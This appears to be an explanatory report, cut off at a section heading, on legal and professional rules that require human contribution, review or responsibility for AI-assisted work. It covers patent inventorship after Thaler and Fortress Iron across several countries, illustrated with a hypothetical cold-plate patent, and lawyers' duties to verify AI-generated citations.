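# Human oversight of AI-assisted invention, analysis and creative work: the requirements other than copyright

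## Why rules require a person when AI can do the work

Human oversight of AI is a person's power and duty to understand, check, change, reject or stop what an AI system produces. Laws, professional codes, contracts and company policies require it for AI-assisted work, which is any invention, analysis, text, program or artistic work for which an AI system produced part or most of the content. Some of these rules require only that someone review the work before it is released. Others require a person to have made part of it, or to sign it and accept the consequences.

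AI now does much of this work well, so rules that require a person can look out of date. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced that he had solved a famous open problem with the help of its AI model Claude, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that presents an answer to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians have struggled with for decades. The paper's named author is "Claude (Anthropic)", according to CafeF's Vietnamese-language report *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). Three lawyers at the firm Freshfields write in Bloomberg Government's *Fusion of AI and Human Talent Puts IP Protection at a Crossroad* (2026) that AI identifies targets and designs molecules in drug discovery, and writes and tests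 code in software, often with little human involvement. But they warn that a patent office may reject an application if nobody can honestly claim to have invented the molecule.

### Five reasons for the rules

Those who write or defend such rules rely on five different reasons, often several at once.

1. The law gives some rights only to persons. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, an inventor must be a human being, so a firm that names its software as the inventor gets no patent.
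2. Someone must be available for questioning and, if need be, for punishment. A judge can summon and fine the lawyer who signed a brief, and can do neither to a program.
3. People catch errors. An engineer who recalculates a load may find the slip before the beam goes up.
4. The work affects other people, who have claims of their own. An actor may refuse to let a studio copy her voice, however good the copy.
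5. Human creators need their living and their credit, and audiences want to know what they are getting. Listeners who paid for a singer's new album may feel cheated when they learn that a program sang it.

The reason from legal rights rests largely on statutory wording. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the inventor on a US patent application, and in 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that an inventor must be human. *AI As A Tool, Not A Legal Actor* (Wang, 2026) explains that the judges relied on the Patent Act's word for inventors, "individuals", and on its pronouns, "himself" and "herself". They did not address inventions that people make with AI's help. Such wording explains why a court rejects a machine as an inventor, but any argument that a legislature should keep the wording has to draw on the remaining reasons.

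In *Humans in the Loop*, three US law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), list nine roles that a policymaker might want a person to play in an automated decision. These include correcting errors, taking the blame, respecting the dignity of the people concerned and preserving human jobs. Two of the nine do not clearly match any of the five reasons above. A person may add friction to slow a machine down, as when a regulator curbs high-frequency trading by requiring human approval of each trade. Or the person may be a "stand-in", whose presence is evidence that somebody did something about the risk, whether or not it helped. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people who now have a role in automated decisions are stand-ins.

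They also complain that policymakers rarely state which role they have in mind. Nobody can tell whether a reviewer is doing any good without knowing what the reviewer is for. Some roles on their list are not meant to make the result more accurate, and a regulator may insist on a person even if performance suffers somewhat.

### Contribution, review and responsibility

The rules come in three kinds. A contribution requirement means that a person must have made a certain part of the work. Patent law is the standard example, since an inventor must have conceived the invention, that is, formed the complete idea of it in their mind. A review requirement means that a person must check the work before anyone uses or publishes it. A responsibility requirement means that a named person or organisation must answer for the work, whoever or whatever made it.

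A person can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose a chemist's AI system proposes a new molecule, and she tests it for months, finds it safe and signs the report to the regulator. Her review is sound and she is responsible for the result, but she may not be the inventor, because the AI supplied the complete idea. Not all lawyers read the American rules so strictly. According to Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI Assisted Inventions*, recognising a valuable AI output and pursuing it may now be enough. A biologist who designs and runs an experiment, but lets a program write the background section with references she never opens, has clearly contributed but has not checked the program's work. An audit partner who signs a report without reading it has taken full responsibility for something he neither made nor checked.

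A related distinction is what happens if the person does nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call someone a "human in the loop" if the process cannot produce a result without her, and a "human on the loop" if it runs by default and she can only interrupt or correct it. A manager who must approve every job offer is in the loop, which they call a gate, while a manager who has ten minutes to veto offers before the system sends them is on the loop, which they call a switch. Baum and Laux are right that approval and veto differ in kind, though most earlier classifications treat them as degrees of automation. If the manager is inattentive, no offers go out under the approval rule, and all of them go out under the veto rule.

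Being a gate is not enough to satisfy every rule that requires a person, though. Under their definitions, a compulsory sign-off makes the signer a gate, "however routine" the signature and even if she added nothing to the content. A signature cannot meet a contribution requirement, which concerns where the content came from. A substantive review requirement concerns whether she understood what she approved. Baum and Laux agree on this point that the person needs the capacity, the information and the authority to use her position in the process, as well as the position itself.

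The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, reflects both ideas. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems under their own authority in their work. It sets strict rules for high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Article 50 covers chatbots, deep fakes and some published text, mainly by requiring labels. The law firm Jones Walker concludes in *Label Me This* (2026) that even there, compliance depends less on the label than on who decides, who checks and who is accountable.

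Researchers who study oversight tend to use the term more narrowly than lawyers do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system in a specific task. In their account, people monitor the system and intervene when something is wrong, and oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The definition suits a hospital or a power station, but it leaves out contribution requirements, because a patent office that insists on a human inventor is not trying to reduce any risk.

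### What changes as AI becomes more accurate

Catching errors is the most straightforward of the five reasons, and it is the one that weakens as AI improves. When a system is inaccurate, the case for a human reviewer can be very strong. Michigan's unemployment agency once used an automated system called MIDAS to find fraudulent claims. Without human involvement, the system flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not reply. A later audit, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers added, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate for a process with human review. After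 a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

Language models can also hallucinate, which means they invent content and present it as fact, such as a court case or reference that does not exist. A reviewer can catch a hallucinated source by looking it up, but it can be harder to tell afterwards who made the mistake. According to Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'*, Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI over allegations that her book contained hallucinated references; she denied that the references were fabrications and described ordinary editing mistakes.

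As errors become rarer, a reviewer has to read more work to find one. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 42 papers on average to find one that needed changing.

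A little arithmetic shows where this leads. Let *e* be the share of statements that the AI gets wrong, *d* the reviewer's detection rate (the share of the errors that the reviewer finds, and here also fixes), and *f* the share of correct statements that the reviewer spoils by "correcting" them. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Human review can make a text worse if the text already contains few errors. If a reviewer finds half the errors and spoils one correct statement in a hundred, then in a text of 1,000 statements with an error rate of 10 per cent, the reviewer removes 50 errors and adds 9. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the same reviewer removes 5 and adds about 10. The break-even point is near 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Gaube and colleagues do list new inaccuracies and biases among the things that human oversight can introduce.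 The calculation also treats all errors as equal, whereas catching one mistake that would have made a bridge collapse can justify introducing many trivial ones.

The detection rate is also unlikely to hold steady. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or against one's own better judgement. Article 14 of the AI Act expressly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency. But a reviewer who found nothing wrong in the last two hundred reports has little reason to suspect the next one, so awareness may not be enough.

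*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, raises a more basic objection. An officer using a narrow tool need not check its workings and only decides whether the output makes sense in a context the officer knows. A general-purpose system does the analysis itself, and the reviewer can find a mistake only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it independently. The saving in labour is then lost. The paper therefore calls it incoherent to promise both the productivity of automated analysis and the safety of human judgement over the same analysis.

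That seems right for work that can't be tested easily, such as an intelligence assessment, but too strong as a general claim, because many answers are far easier to check than to find. Anyone can look up a court case in a minute. Mathematicians can now have a computer do much of their checking. Anthropic published its invariant subspace proof with 3,640 lines in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step of an argument. The software could not confirm that the formal statement expressed the famous question rather than a weaker one, and CafeF notes that a person still has to read that part. The person has less to check in this case, because they review what the question means and leave the steps of the proof to the software.

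Rules also require a person so that someone can answer for the work, and greater accuracy does little to remove that need. A system that errs once in a million cases still wrongs somebody, who will want an explanation, compensation or a professional to lose their licence, and will need a person or an organisation to hold responsible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a person is needed because people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility. The paper also argues that people have a practical judgement that nobody can write down as rules, because programmers would otherwise have written it into the machines. This second argument is much weaker. Current systems learn from examples, so the lack of written rules does not show that they cannot acquire this judgement. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can fairly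 bear responsibility only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Critics object that when any of these is missing, the rule blames the wrong person.

The need for consent doesn't depend on quality either. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a case that Wang discusses, the plaintiff complained of an AI-generated reproduction of a voice, and the court applied the usual law on false association and false advertising. A more faithful copy would hardly have answered the complaint. Arguments from dignity vary on this point, and Crootof and colleagues separate two versions. On the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces that person to an object, even if the decision is correct. On the weaker version, a person should be involved because a person can consider the particular circumstances and hear objections, so the argument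 would lose force if machines came to do those things well. They cite one study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them.

Protecting human creators becomes more urgent as AI improves, because a program threatens songwriters' jobs only if it writes good songs. According to Mondaq's *AI In The Art Market, Part 3*, writers and visual artists fear that AI will dilute the economic value of their labour, while others expect it to become one more tool, as photography did. Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a person whom a rule keeps in place to save a job, and they observe that it hardly matters how well such a person contributes. It would therefore be a mistake to judge such a rule by whether it improves the product. Audience trust is harder to predict, because it depends on people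 caring who made a work, and that may change.

### The boundary with copyright

Probably the best-known human requirement is in copyright, which protects only human expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this rule to works made with generative AI. Thaler, the patent applicant, also tried to register copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*,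 2026). Copyright determines who, if anyone, owns an expression. Inventorship, professional review and the duty to answer for a piece of work follow other rules, so a report in which nobody holds copyright may still need a reviewer and a signature.

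## Patents: the person who must have conceived the invention

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, usually twenty years. In most countries this right belongs first to the inventor, who may then pass it to an employer or a buyer, so a patent with no inventor would have no first owner. Patent offices therefore want to know where the idea came from.

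The requirement applies when someone files an application, and in the United States it applies to the claims, the numbered sentences at the end of a patent that define what the owner may forbid. A patent on a bicycle brake might have one claim to the brake itself and nine narrower claims that each add a feature, such as a particular spring. American lawyers look for the people who invented what the claims cover, even if the description runs to fifty pages.

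### The American test

The USPTO's notice of 28 November 2025 sets out the test for inventorship. Only a natural person can qualify as an inventor, a rule the Office took from *Thaler v. Vidal*, the 2022 decision on Stephen Thaler's AI system, DABUS. If an application lists an AI system as an inventor, the examiner should reject every claim, even if the application also lists people.

The person must also have conceived the invention, which means forming in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal, such as "a battery that charges in five minutes", is not enough, and neither is a research plan. The idea of a particular electrolyte with a particular anode in stated proportions may be a conception, even if nobody has built the battery yet. The inventor must know every feature of the claim clearly enough that someone of ordinary skill could make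 the invention without extensive research or experiment. She must also be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise she cannot prove that she had a complete idea of it.

The Office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. It accepts that these systems can generate ideas, but relies on cases in which inventors received help without their helpers becoming co-inventors. Samuel Morse got advice on his telegraph from the best scientists he could find, and in 1853 the Supreme Court held that he was still the inventor.

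When several people work on an invention, the Office applies the three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a dispute about human inventors. To qualify as an inventor, each person must have contributed significantly to the conception of the invention or to its reduction to practice, which means making it work. The contribution must not be insignificant when measured against the whole invention, and the person must have done more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

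The problem with the Office's February 2024 guidance was that it used these factors to compare a person with a machine. Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India's DABUS Position* (2026) explains that the guidance asked whether the human's contribution to an AI-assisted invention was significant enough. The 2025 notice withdraws that guidance entirely and applies the factors only among humans. The Office reasons that an AI system is not a person, so one human working with an AI raises no question of joint inventorship.

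The 2025 notice may be no more lenient than the 2024 guidance, although it appears to be. Under the 2024 guidance, an engineer could supply a significant part of the idea, take the rest from a machine and still be the inventor. The 2025 notice has no category for a conception shared by a person and a machine, so the question is whether the engineer conceived the whole of what she claims. Whether this is stricter depends on how courts treat the ideas that came from the machine, and the notice can be read either way.

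On a generous reading, conception depends on what the inventor knows. The Office asks whether she "possessed knowledge of all the limitations of the claimed invention", and an engineer who reads an AI's proposal, understands it and can describe every part of it has that knowledge. Lawyers who think it may now be enough to recognise a valuable output are relying on something like this reading. On a strict reading, conception means forming an idea, and someone who reads a finished idea has only learned it. The old cases about help from others do not settle the question, because the helpers supplied materials, explanations or known techniques. If a human helper had supplied the complete invention, the helper would have been the inventor.

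The notice's rule on plant patents gives some support to the strict reading. To get a plant patent, a breeder must have contributed to creating the plant, as well as recognising that it was unique and reproducing it. But Congress wrote special wording for plant patents, so the same requirement does not automatically apply to machines and molecules.

Examiners will seldom have to choose between these readings. The Office presumes that the people named in an application are the true inventors. Applicants also generally don't have to disclose that they used AI, according to the law firm Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), although they must disclose anything they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. The question is much more likely to come up years later, when the patent's owner sues a competitor and the competitor's lawyers demand the notebooks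 and chat logs.

### Fortress Iron and the missing inventor

The leading recent case on patents that leave out an inventor did not involve AI. Fortress Iron, which sells fences and railings, sued Digger Specialties over a deck-railing product. While Fortress was developing its own design, the cables could rotate when tightened. Two employees of its Chinese partner, Hua-Ping Huang and Afonso Lin, proposed changes that fixed the fault, and Fortress included those changes in the final product, according to Expert Institute's *Federal Circuit Invalidates Fortress Iron Patents Under § 256*. The patents named only Fortress's own people as inventors. During the lawsuit, Digger pointed out that others had contributed, and Fortress realised that it should have named both men, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Fortress Iron L.P. v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2024).

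Section 256 of the Patent Act lets owners correct such mistakes, but a court can order a correction only after notice to "all parties concerned" and a chance for them to be heard. Fortress was able to add Lin, but Huang had left the Chinese company in 2016 without a forwarding address. Fortress could not find him to give him notice, so the district court could not correct the patents and held them invalid.

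On 2 April 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed. According to Capitanelli, Bazrod and Puknys (2026), in *Federal Circuit Affirms District Court's Invalidation of Patents*, the judges held that "whoever invents" in the Patent Act means all of the inventors, so correctly naming only some of them was not enough. Section 256 provides that omitting an inventor does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct the omission, and the judges inferred that an omission nobody can correct does invalidate it.

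In Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the company's lawyers argued that Huang had no stake left to protect. Under Chinese law his rights had passed to his employer, which had assigned them to Fortress. They warned that the ruling would give every co-inventor a "kill switch", since an engineer who had moved to a rival could destroy her old employer's patent by refusing to let a court add her name. The judges did not expressly recognise such a right; Fortress infers it from their reasoning. The lawyers also acknowledged in a footnote that Fortress had looked for Huang again after losing and had found him.

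### Can one AI-conceived claim ruin a whole patent?

The law firm Crowell & Moring soon applied the ruling to AI in *Who Invented That?* (2026). The paper describes a hypothetical case in which a patent names human inventors, but a defendant discovers that an AI alone conceived the claimed invention. A missing human inventor may turn up, as Huang did, but an AI can never lawfully be an inventor, so the owner would have nobody to name on the patent and apparently no way to save it.

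That is convincing if every claim came from a machine. A patent in which people conceived nine claims and an AI conceived one is more alarming. In US law, a person who contributes to the conception of a single claim can be a joint inventor of the patent, and the owner must name every joint inventor. If the AI's part in that one claim would have made a human a joint inventor, the patent omits a contributor, and the owner cannot correct the omission because the law does not let anyone name a machine. Under *Fortress Iron*, the whole patent would be invalid, including the nine claims that people conceived.

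The argument is inconsistent because it treats the AI as an inventor when claiming that one is missing, but not when the owner tries to add it. Under *Thaler v. Vidal*, only a human being can be an inventor, so an owner who doesn't name the AI hasn't left out an inventor. *Fortress Iron* requires a patent to name all of its inventors, and this patent does. The argument would also imply that a great many existing patents are invalid, since software has shaped features of the inventions they cover.

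If no person conceived one claim in a patent, nobody invented it in the sense of the statute, and that claim probably ought to fail. But the Patent Act presumes each claim valid independently of the others, so the obvious remedy is to strike out that claim and leave the rest. On the generous reading of conception, the claim would not fail on this ground, because the engineer who understood and adopted the AI's idea would have conceived it. US courts have not decided the point.

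One claim can also bring down a whole patent under a more ordinary rule. US courts refuse to enforce any part of a patent if the applicant deliberately deceived the Office about something material, and inventorship can be material. An engineer who swears that she invented a feature, knowing that she copied it from a chatbot, gives the defendant this argument. The defendant would have to prove that she meant to deceive, and an honest mistake about the law would not be enough. Crowell & Moring's advice to obtain claims that each reflect human invention is therefore prudent even if the argument from *Fortress Iron* fails.

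### An invented patent with ten claims

Suppose an engineer designs a cold plate, a flat metal plate with coolant running through it, to keep an electric bus's battery from overheating. She uses a general-purpose AI model throughout, and her company files a patent application with ten claims. For each claim, the table gives what she conceived, what the AI supplied, the record that proves it, and how safe the claim looks under the American test.

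| Claim | What the engineer conceived | What the AI supplied | Record | Human conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A plate whose channels narrow towards the outlet, so that the coolant speeds up as it warms | The whole idea | Nothing | Notebook sketch, dated before her first AI session | Clear |
| 2. The plate of claim 1, with channels that narrow by 30 to 40 per cent | The narrowing, and the temperature limit that it had to meet | The range, from a simulation that she set up | Her settings and the output file | Probable |
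| 3. The plate of claim 1, with inlet and outlet on the same edge | The arrangement | A clean drawing of it | Her rough sketch and the later drawing | Clear |
| 4. The plate of claim 1, with overlapping fins like fish scales on the channel walls | Nothing beyond claim 1 | The fins, with dimensions | Her prompt asking for improvements, the answer, and her e-mail: "fine, add it" | Doubtful |
| 5. The plate of claim 1, with slanted ridges that sweep air bubbles to the outlet | The use of the ridges against bubbles, which a bench test confirmed | Forty ridge patterns in order of pressure loss, with nothing about bubbles | The list, her note on why she chose number 31, and the test log | Arguable |
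| 6. The plate of claim 1, in a common aluminium alloy | The plate, and the choice of alloy | A list of alloys from any handbook | The list and her reason for choosing | Clear |
| 7. The plate of claim 1, with a bypass valve that opens when a channel clogs | The plate only; a technician thought of the valve | A leak calculation | Minutes of the meeting where the technician drew it | Clear, if the patent also names the technician |
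| 8. A method of making the plate by pressing and brazing two sheets | The sequence of steps | The wording, and a routine brazing temperature | Her process sheet and edited draft | Clear |
| 9. The plate of claim 1, with a new coating against corrosion | The wish for a coating that would survive the coolant | A specific compound, which nobody made or tested | The prompt and the answer | Very doubtful |
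| 10. A method of running the pump faster as the hottest cell warms | The control rule | The program code | Her written specification, older than the code | Clear |

Claim 7, the bypass valve, most resembles *Fortress Iron*. If the company concentrates on the AI and forgets the technician, it has left out a human inventor, and the defendant can challenge the patent under existing law. The company can probably correct the omission while the technician is alive, can be found and is willing to cooperate.

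The engineer merely accepted the fish-scale fins in claim 4. On the strict reading, she conceived nothing that the claim adds to claim 1. On the generous reading, she may have conceived all of it, because by the time of filing she understood the fins and could describe them. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) advises companies not to assume that running the tool makes someone an inventor, and adds that neither prompting nor accepting an output settles the question by itself. Intepat's examples similarly suggest that a researcher who describes a broad problem and takes the first solution offered has something closer to a research plan than a conception. Dropping the claim is probably sensible, because claim 1 already covers every plate with narrowing channels, with or without fins. Claim 4 matters only as a fallback if claim 1 is too broad.

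The ridges in claim 5 are a harder case. Normally an inventor conceives an invention before making it work, which patent law calls reduction to practice. In some fields, especially chemistry and biology, a researcher can't have a definite idea of the invention until an experiment succeeds. The law then treats the two steps as happening at the same moment, under the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991) the Federal Circuit applied the doctrine to a gene, because nobody could have conceived the gene before isolating it. Under the 2024 guidance, a successful experiment on an AI's output might have shown a significant human contribution. The 2025 notice does not mention the doctrine, but it applies the ordinary law to all inventions, so the doctrine presumably survives.

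It helps the engineer only up to a point. Cold plates are fairly predictable, and a court might find that the AI's drawing was already a complete design and that her test merely confirmed it. Confirming that someone else's invention works does not make a person an inventor. Her better argument is that the AI had not offered a solution to the bubble problem. It had ranked number 31 for a different purpose, and she saw what the pattern could do. Her position also depends on the wording of the claim. If it covers a ridged plate that sweeps bubbles to the outlet, she conceived an essential part of what it covers. She would have a much weaker case if it covered the geometry alone.

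Claim 2 shows that even routine use of AI can need care. The engineer designed the architecture and the software optimised a number, which Intepat regards as plausible support for her conception of the architecture. But once a claim includes the number, somebody must have conceived that too. Here she set the temperature limit and built the simulation that produced the range, so the range looks like the result of her own experiment. If she had simply asked a chatbot for a good range, claim 2 would look more like the fins.

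The coating in claim 9 fails more than one requirement. The person who asked for a coating that survives the coolant only set a goal. The AI supplied the compound, so that person did not conceive it. A patent must also teach a skilled reader how to make and use the invention, which is hard to do for a compound that nobody has made.

### What the records can and cannot prove

The most useful record in the table is the notebook sketch for claim 1, because it predates the first AI session. Intepat recommends writing down the problem in the inventor's own words before she uses AI, the constraints she chose, the AI proposals she rejected or changed and why, and the point at which the complete solution became definite. Novak Druce Carroll adds dated drawings, code changes and test records, and suggests rechecking the list of inventors whenever the lawyers amend the claims. A claim added two years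 later may cover a feature whose origin nobody had traced.

Crowell & Moring points out that the records should establish conception, and that evidence of human supervision is not enough. A log showing that the engineer approved every AI output would satisfy many review requirements, but for claim 4 it would prove only that she approved the fins, not that she conceived them.

Good records can also help a defendant, because the chat log that supports the patent claim to the ridges also shows exactly how the fins came about. A company that keeps no logs avoids this, but it must rely on an inventor's memory of events several years old, and US courts want corroboration for an inventor's account of what she conceived. Keeping the logs and dropping the doubtful claims seems better than keeping no logs and hoping that nobody questions who conceived the invention.

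### The same machine in other countries

Thaler applied for patents on DABUS's output in many countries, so the cases show how different offices treat nearly the same facts. Only South Africa has granted a patent with an AI as inventor, and its office checks only formal requirements, as Baker McKenzie's *Do AIs Dream of Being an Inventor* points out. Elsewhere, his attempts to name DABUS as inventor failed. Countries also disagree about whether Thaler could name himself as inventor.

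In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had induced the AI system DABUS to generate the invention. The judges required a human contribution that had significantly influenced the overall success, but held that its type and intensity were not decisive. They thought that an applicant could always name at least one person, even an applicant who believed that an AI had done most of the work. Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, criticises this as a surface-level approach to inventorship. The criticism seems fair, because a standard that every applicant can meet does not help to identify the inventor.

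Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result on 26 June 2025 and described Thaler's role in more detail. He was at least involved in supplying data and training DABUS, he accepted its finished solutions, and he recognised that they were an invention eligible for protection. The court found that this was enough influence overall. An engineer who uses a commercial model does only the last two of these things, so the ruling does not clearly cover her. Novagraaf's *AI-assisted inventions* takes the general position that owning or operating an AI without intellectual input is not enough.

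The European Patent Office refused him. In *T 0528/25*, decided on 5 February 2026, an EPO Board of Appeal reasoned that developing an invention with AI always takes some human input, so it is possible in principle to identify a person who made a "causal contribution" and regard that person as the inventor. The Board expressly left open what kind of human contribution suffices, so the decision does not establish that any causal contribution is enough.

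Thaler lost because he was open about the machine's role. The official form named him as inventor, but an addendum stated that DABUS had conceived the invention. The Board found the two statements contradictory and could not tell whom he was designating. It also noted that, by his account, the machine had identified what was new and important about the result, which the Board called "the core work of an inventor". Thaler then offered a form with only his name on it, but the Board refused to admit it so late because he had turned down two earlier invitations to file a new request. Just Patent Law (2026) notes that his patent family is still pending because he has filed a further divisional application, a follow-on from the refused one.

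The EPO does not verify whether the named inventor is the true one, so an applicant who names herself will normally pass this step even if a machine conceived the invention, while one who explains that the machine conceived it will fail. Thaler told the Board that he had added the explanation partly because misrepresenting oneself as an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions.

In China, an inventor must have made "creative contributions to the substantive features" of the invention. The Supreme People's Court recently explained this phrase in a dispute between humans, according to Eagle IP's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Public Decision Defining China's Inventorship Standard* (2026). In early 2020, a hospital doctor, Dr Guo, suggested that drugs that block the male hormone receptor might treat COVID-19. A company that owned such a drug patented this use without naming him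 as an inventor. During examination, it deleted the claims to the original virus and kept those to later variants. The court held that Dr Guo was still an inventor because his concept was the starting point of the whole invention. It treated finding the problem and proposing the inventive concept as critical contributions.

This differs from the American method, which examines each claim separately. The engineer's contribution to the cold plate as a whole would probably make her an inventor in China even if the fins in claim 4 came entirely from the AI. But Dr Guo's proposal named a class of drug and a disease, so the ruling offers little support to someone who only asked a machine for improvements. Leaving out an inventor is also less risky in China. According to Eagle IP, the omission alone is not a ground for invalidating a Chinese patent, although bad faith may lead to a challenge. China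 has not settled how it will treat a human contribution to an AI's invention. The examination guidelines require inventors to be natural persons, and Thaler's challenge in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court is still pending, according to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*.

South Korea has gone furthest in telling applicants what will fail. A guide issued by its intellectual property office on 9 June 2026 requires a person to contribute substantively to creating the invention. Someone who types a general instruction into an AI and files the output unchanged cannot get a patent, and a patent granted on that basis is invalid. An examiner who doubts the named inventor can object and ask for research notes or an inventor's confirmation, according to 이's *AI 특허출원, 인간이 '창작활동' 기여해야 인정*. The guide also covers cases like the untested coating in claim 9. An applicant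 who files an AI's candidate substance without confirming it by experiment faces refusal, or invalidity after grant. Obtaining a patent by passing off AI-generated test results as real experiments can bring up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, according to 박's *"AI는 발명자 안돼"…사람이 발명에 기여해야 '특허' 인정* (2026).

Japan has settled who can be an inventor, but not how much a human must contribute. Its Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that the Patent Act protects only inventions made by natural persons. The judgment became final when the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation for software law. The High Court had refused to extend the existing Act to inventions machines make on their own, and SOFTIC expects the legislature to take up the question.

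The Indian Patent Office refused the DABUS application on 15 April 2026. IP Helpdesk's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026) describes this as the country's first substantive decision on the subject. The official found that the invention lacked an inventive step and, separately, that DABUS could not hold rights or make the declarations that the Act requires of an inventor. Owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to its output. He appealed to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to the Patent Office on 30 July and listed the case again for 18 September. Intepat found no published Indian test for how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted invention.

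The engineer got the fish-scale fins by asking the AI for a better cold plate. She understood the answer, liked it and changed nothing. If her company files an application for the fins alone and names her as the inventor, the EPO would accept the designation and probably never check it, since competitors cannot oppose a European patent there for naming the wrong inventor. The German judges would quite possibly regard her prompt and her choice as enough influence. In Korea, the same facts match the guide's description of what cannot be patented, and a suspicious examiner could ask for notes that she does not have. The USPTO would presume that she was the inventor, and the company would learn whether that was true only if it sued someone for infringement.

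The company cannot treat these as separate problems, because a patent application often relies on the date of an earlier one abroad. The USPTO allows this only if the two applications share an inventor who is a natural person, and it rejects a claim to the date of a foreign application that names an AI as the sole inventor. Wording accepted in one country can also be used against the company in another. A form stating that the engineer "induced" an AI to generate the fins would be acceptable in Germany, but an American defendant could cite it in court as an admission that she did not conceive them.

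## Lawyers: the duty to check what they sign

A patent application must name a person who thought of the invention, but a legal brief doesn't have to identify who thought of its arguments. A lawyer may copy an argument from an old file, and in most American courts she may take one from a chatbot, provided that she signs the brief and takes responsibility for it.

Lawyers in countries such as the United States and England argue largely from earlier judgments. To show that a landlord must return a deposit, a lawyer cites the cases that established the point, with the volume and page where the judge can find them. A case hallucinated by an AI can also have a name, volume, page and quotation, and its citation looks just like a real one.

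### What the signature certifies

In the US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer must sign every paper she files. By filing it, she certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said that lawyers must, at the very least, read the authorities they rely on. Reading a case confirms that it exists and shows whether it supports the argument.

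Lawyers call this duty non-delegable. The signer may have a paralegal draft the brief or a program look up the cases, but she is responsible for their mistakes. This is stricter than ordinary negligence law, in which someone who carefully chooses an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's mistakes. Rule 11 is stricter still. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a signer vouches that she has applied her own judgement, and that she can't leave this to a trusted partner or subordinate. Strictly, then, a lawyer who signs a flawless brief without reading it has broken the rule, though courts will hardly ever find out because nobody has a reason to ask.

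The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is looser in one respect. It says, as quoted by the legal data company Vaquill (2026), that the right amount of verification depends on the AI tool and the task. That makes sense for a summary of ten thousand e-mails but little sense for citations, which are quick to check and worthless if false. *Park* does not let the amount of checking vary for citations, and the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* advises lawyers to validate every one.

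A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, meaning a penalty, but it must go no further than deterrence requires. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the signer normally has 21 days to withdraw the paper and avoid them. The signer has no such period when the judge raises the matter herself, so the Second Circuit requires her to find bad faith, not just carelessness, before imposing sanctions. A lawyer acts in bad faith if he knows that his citations are probably false and avoids finding out.

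State courts have their own rules. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 in a ruling by Justice Fisher.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

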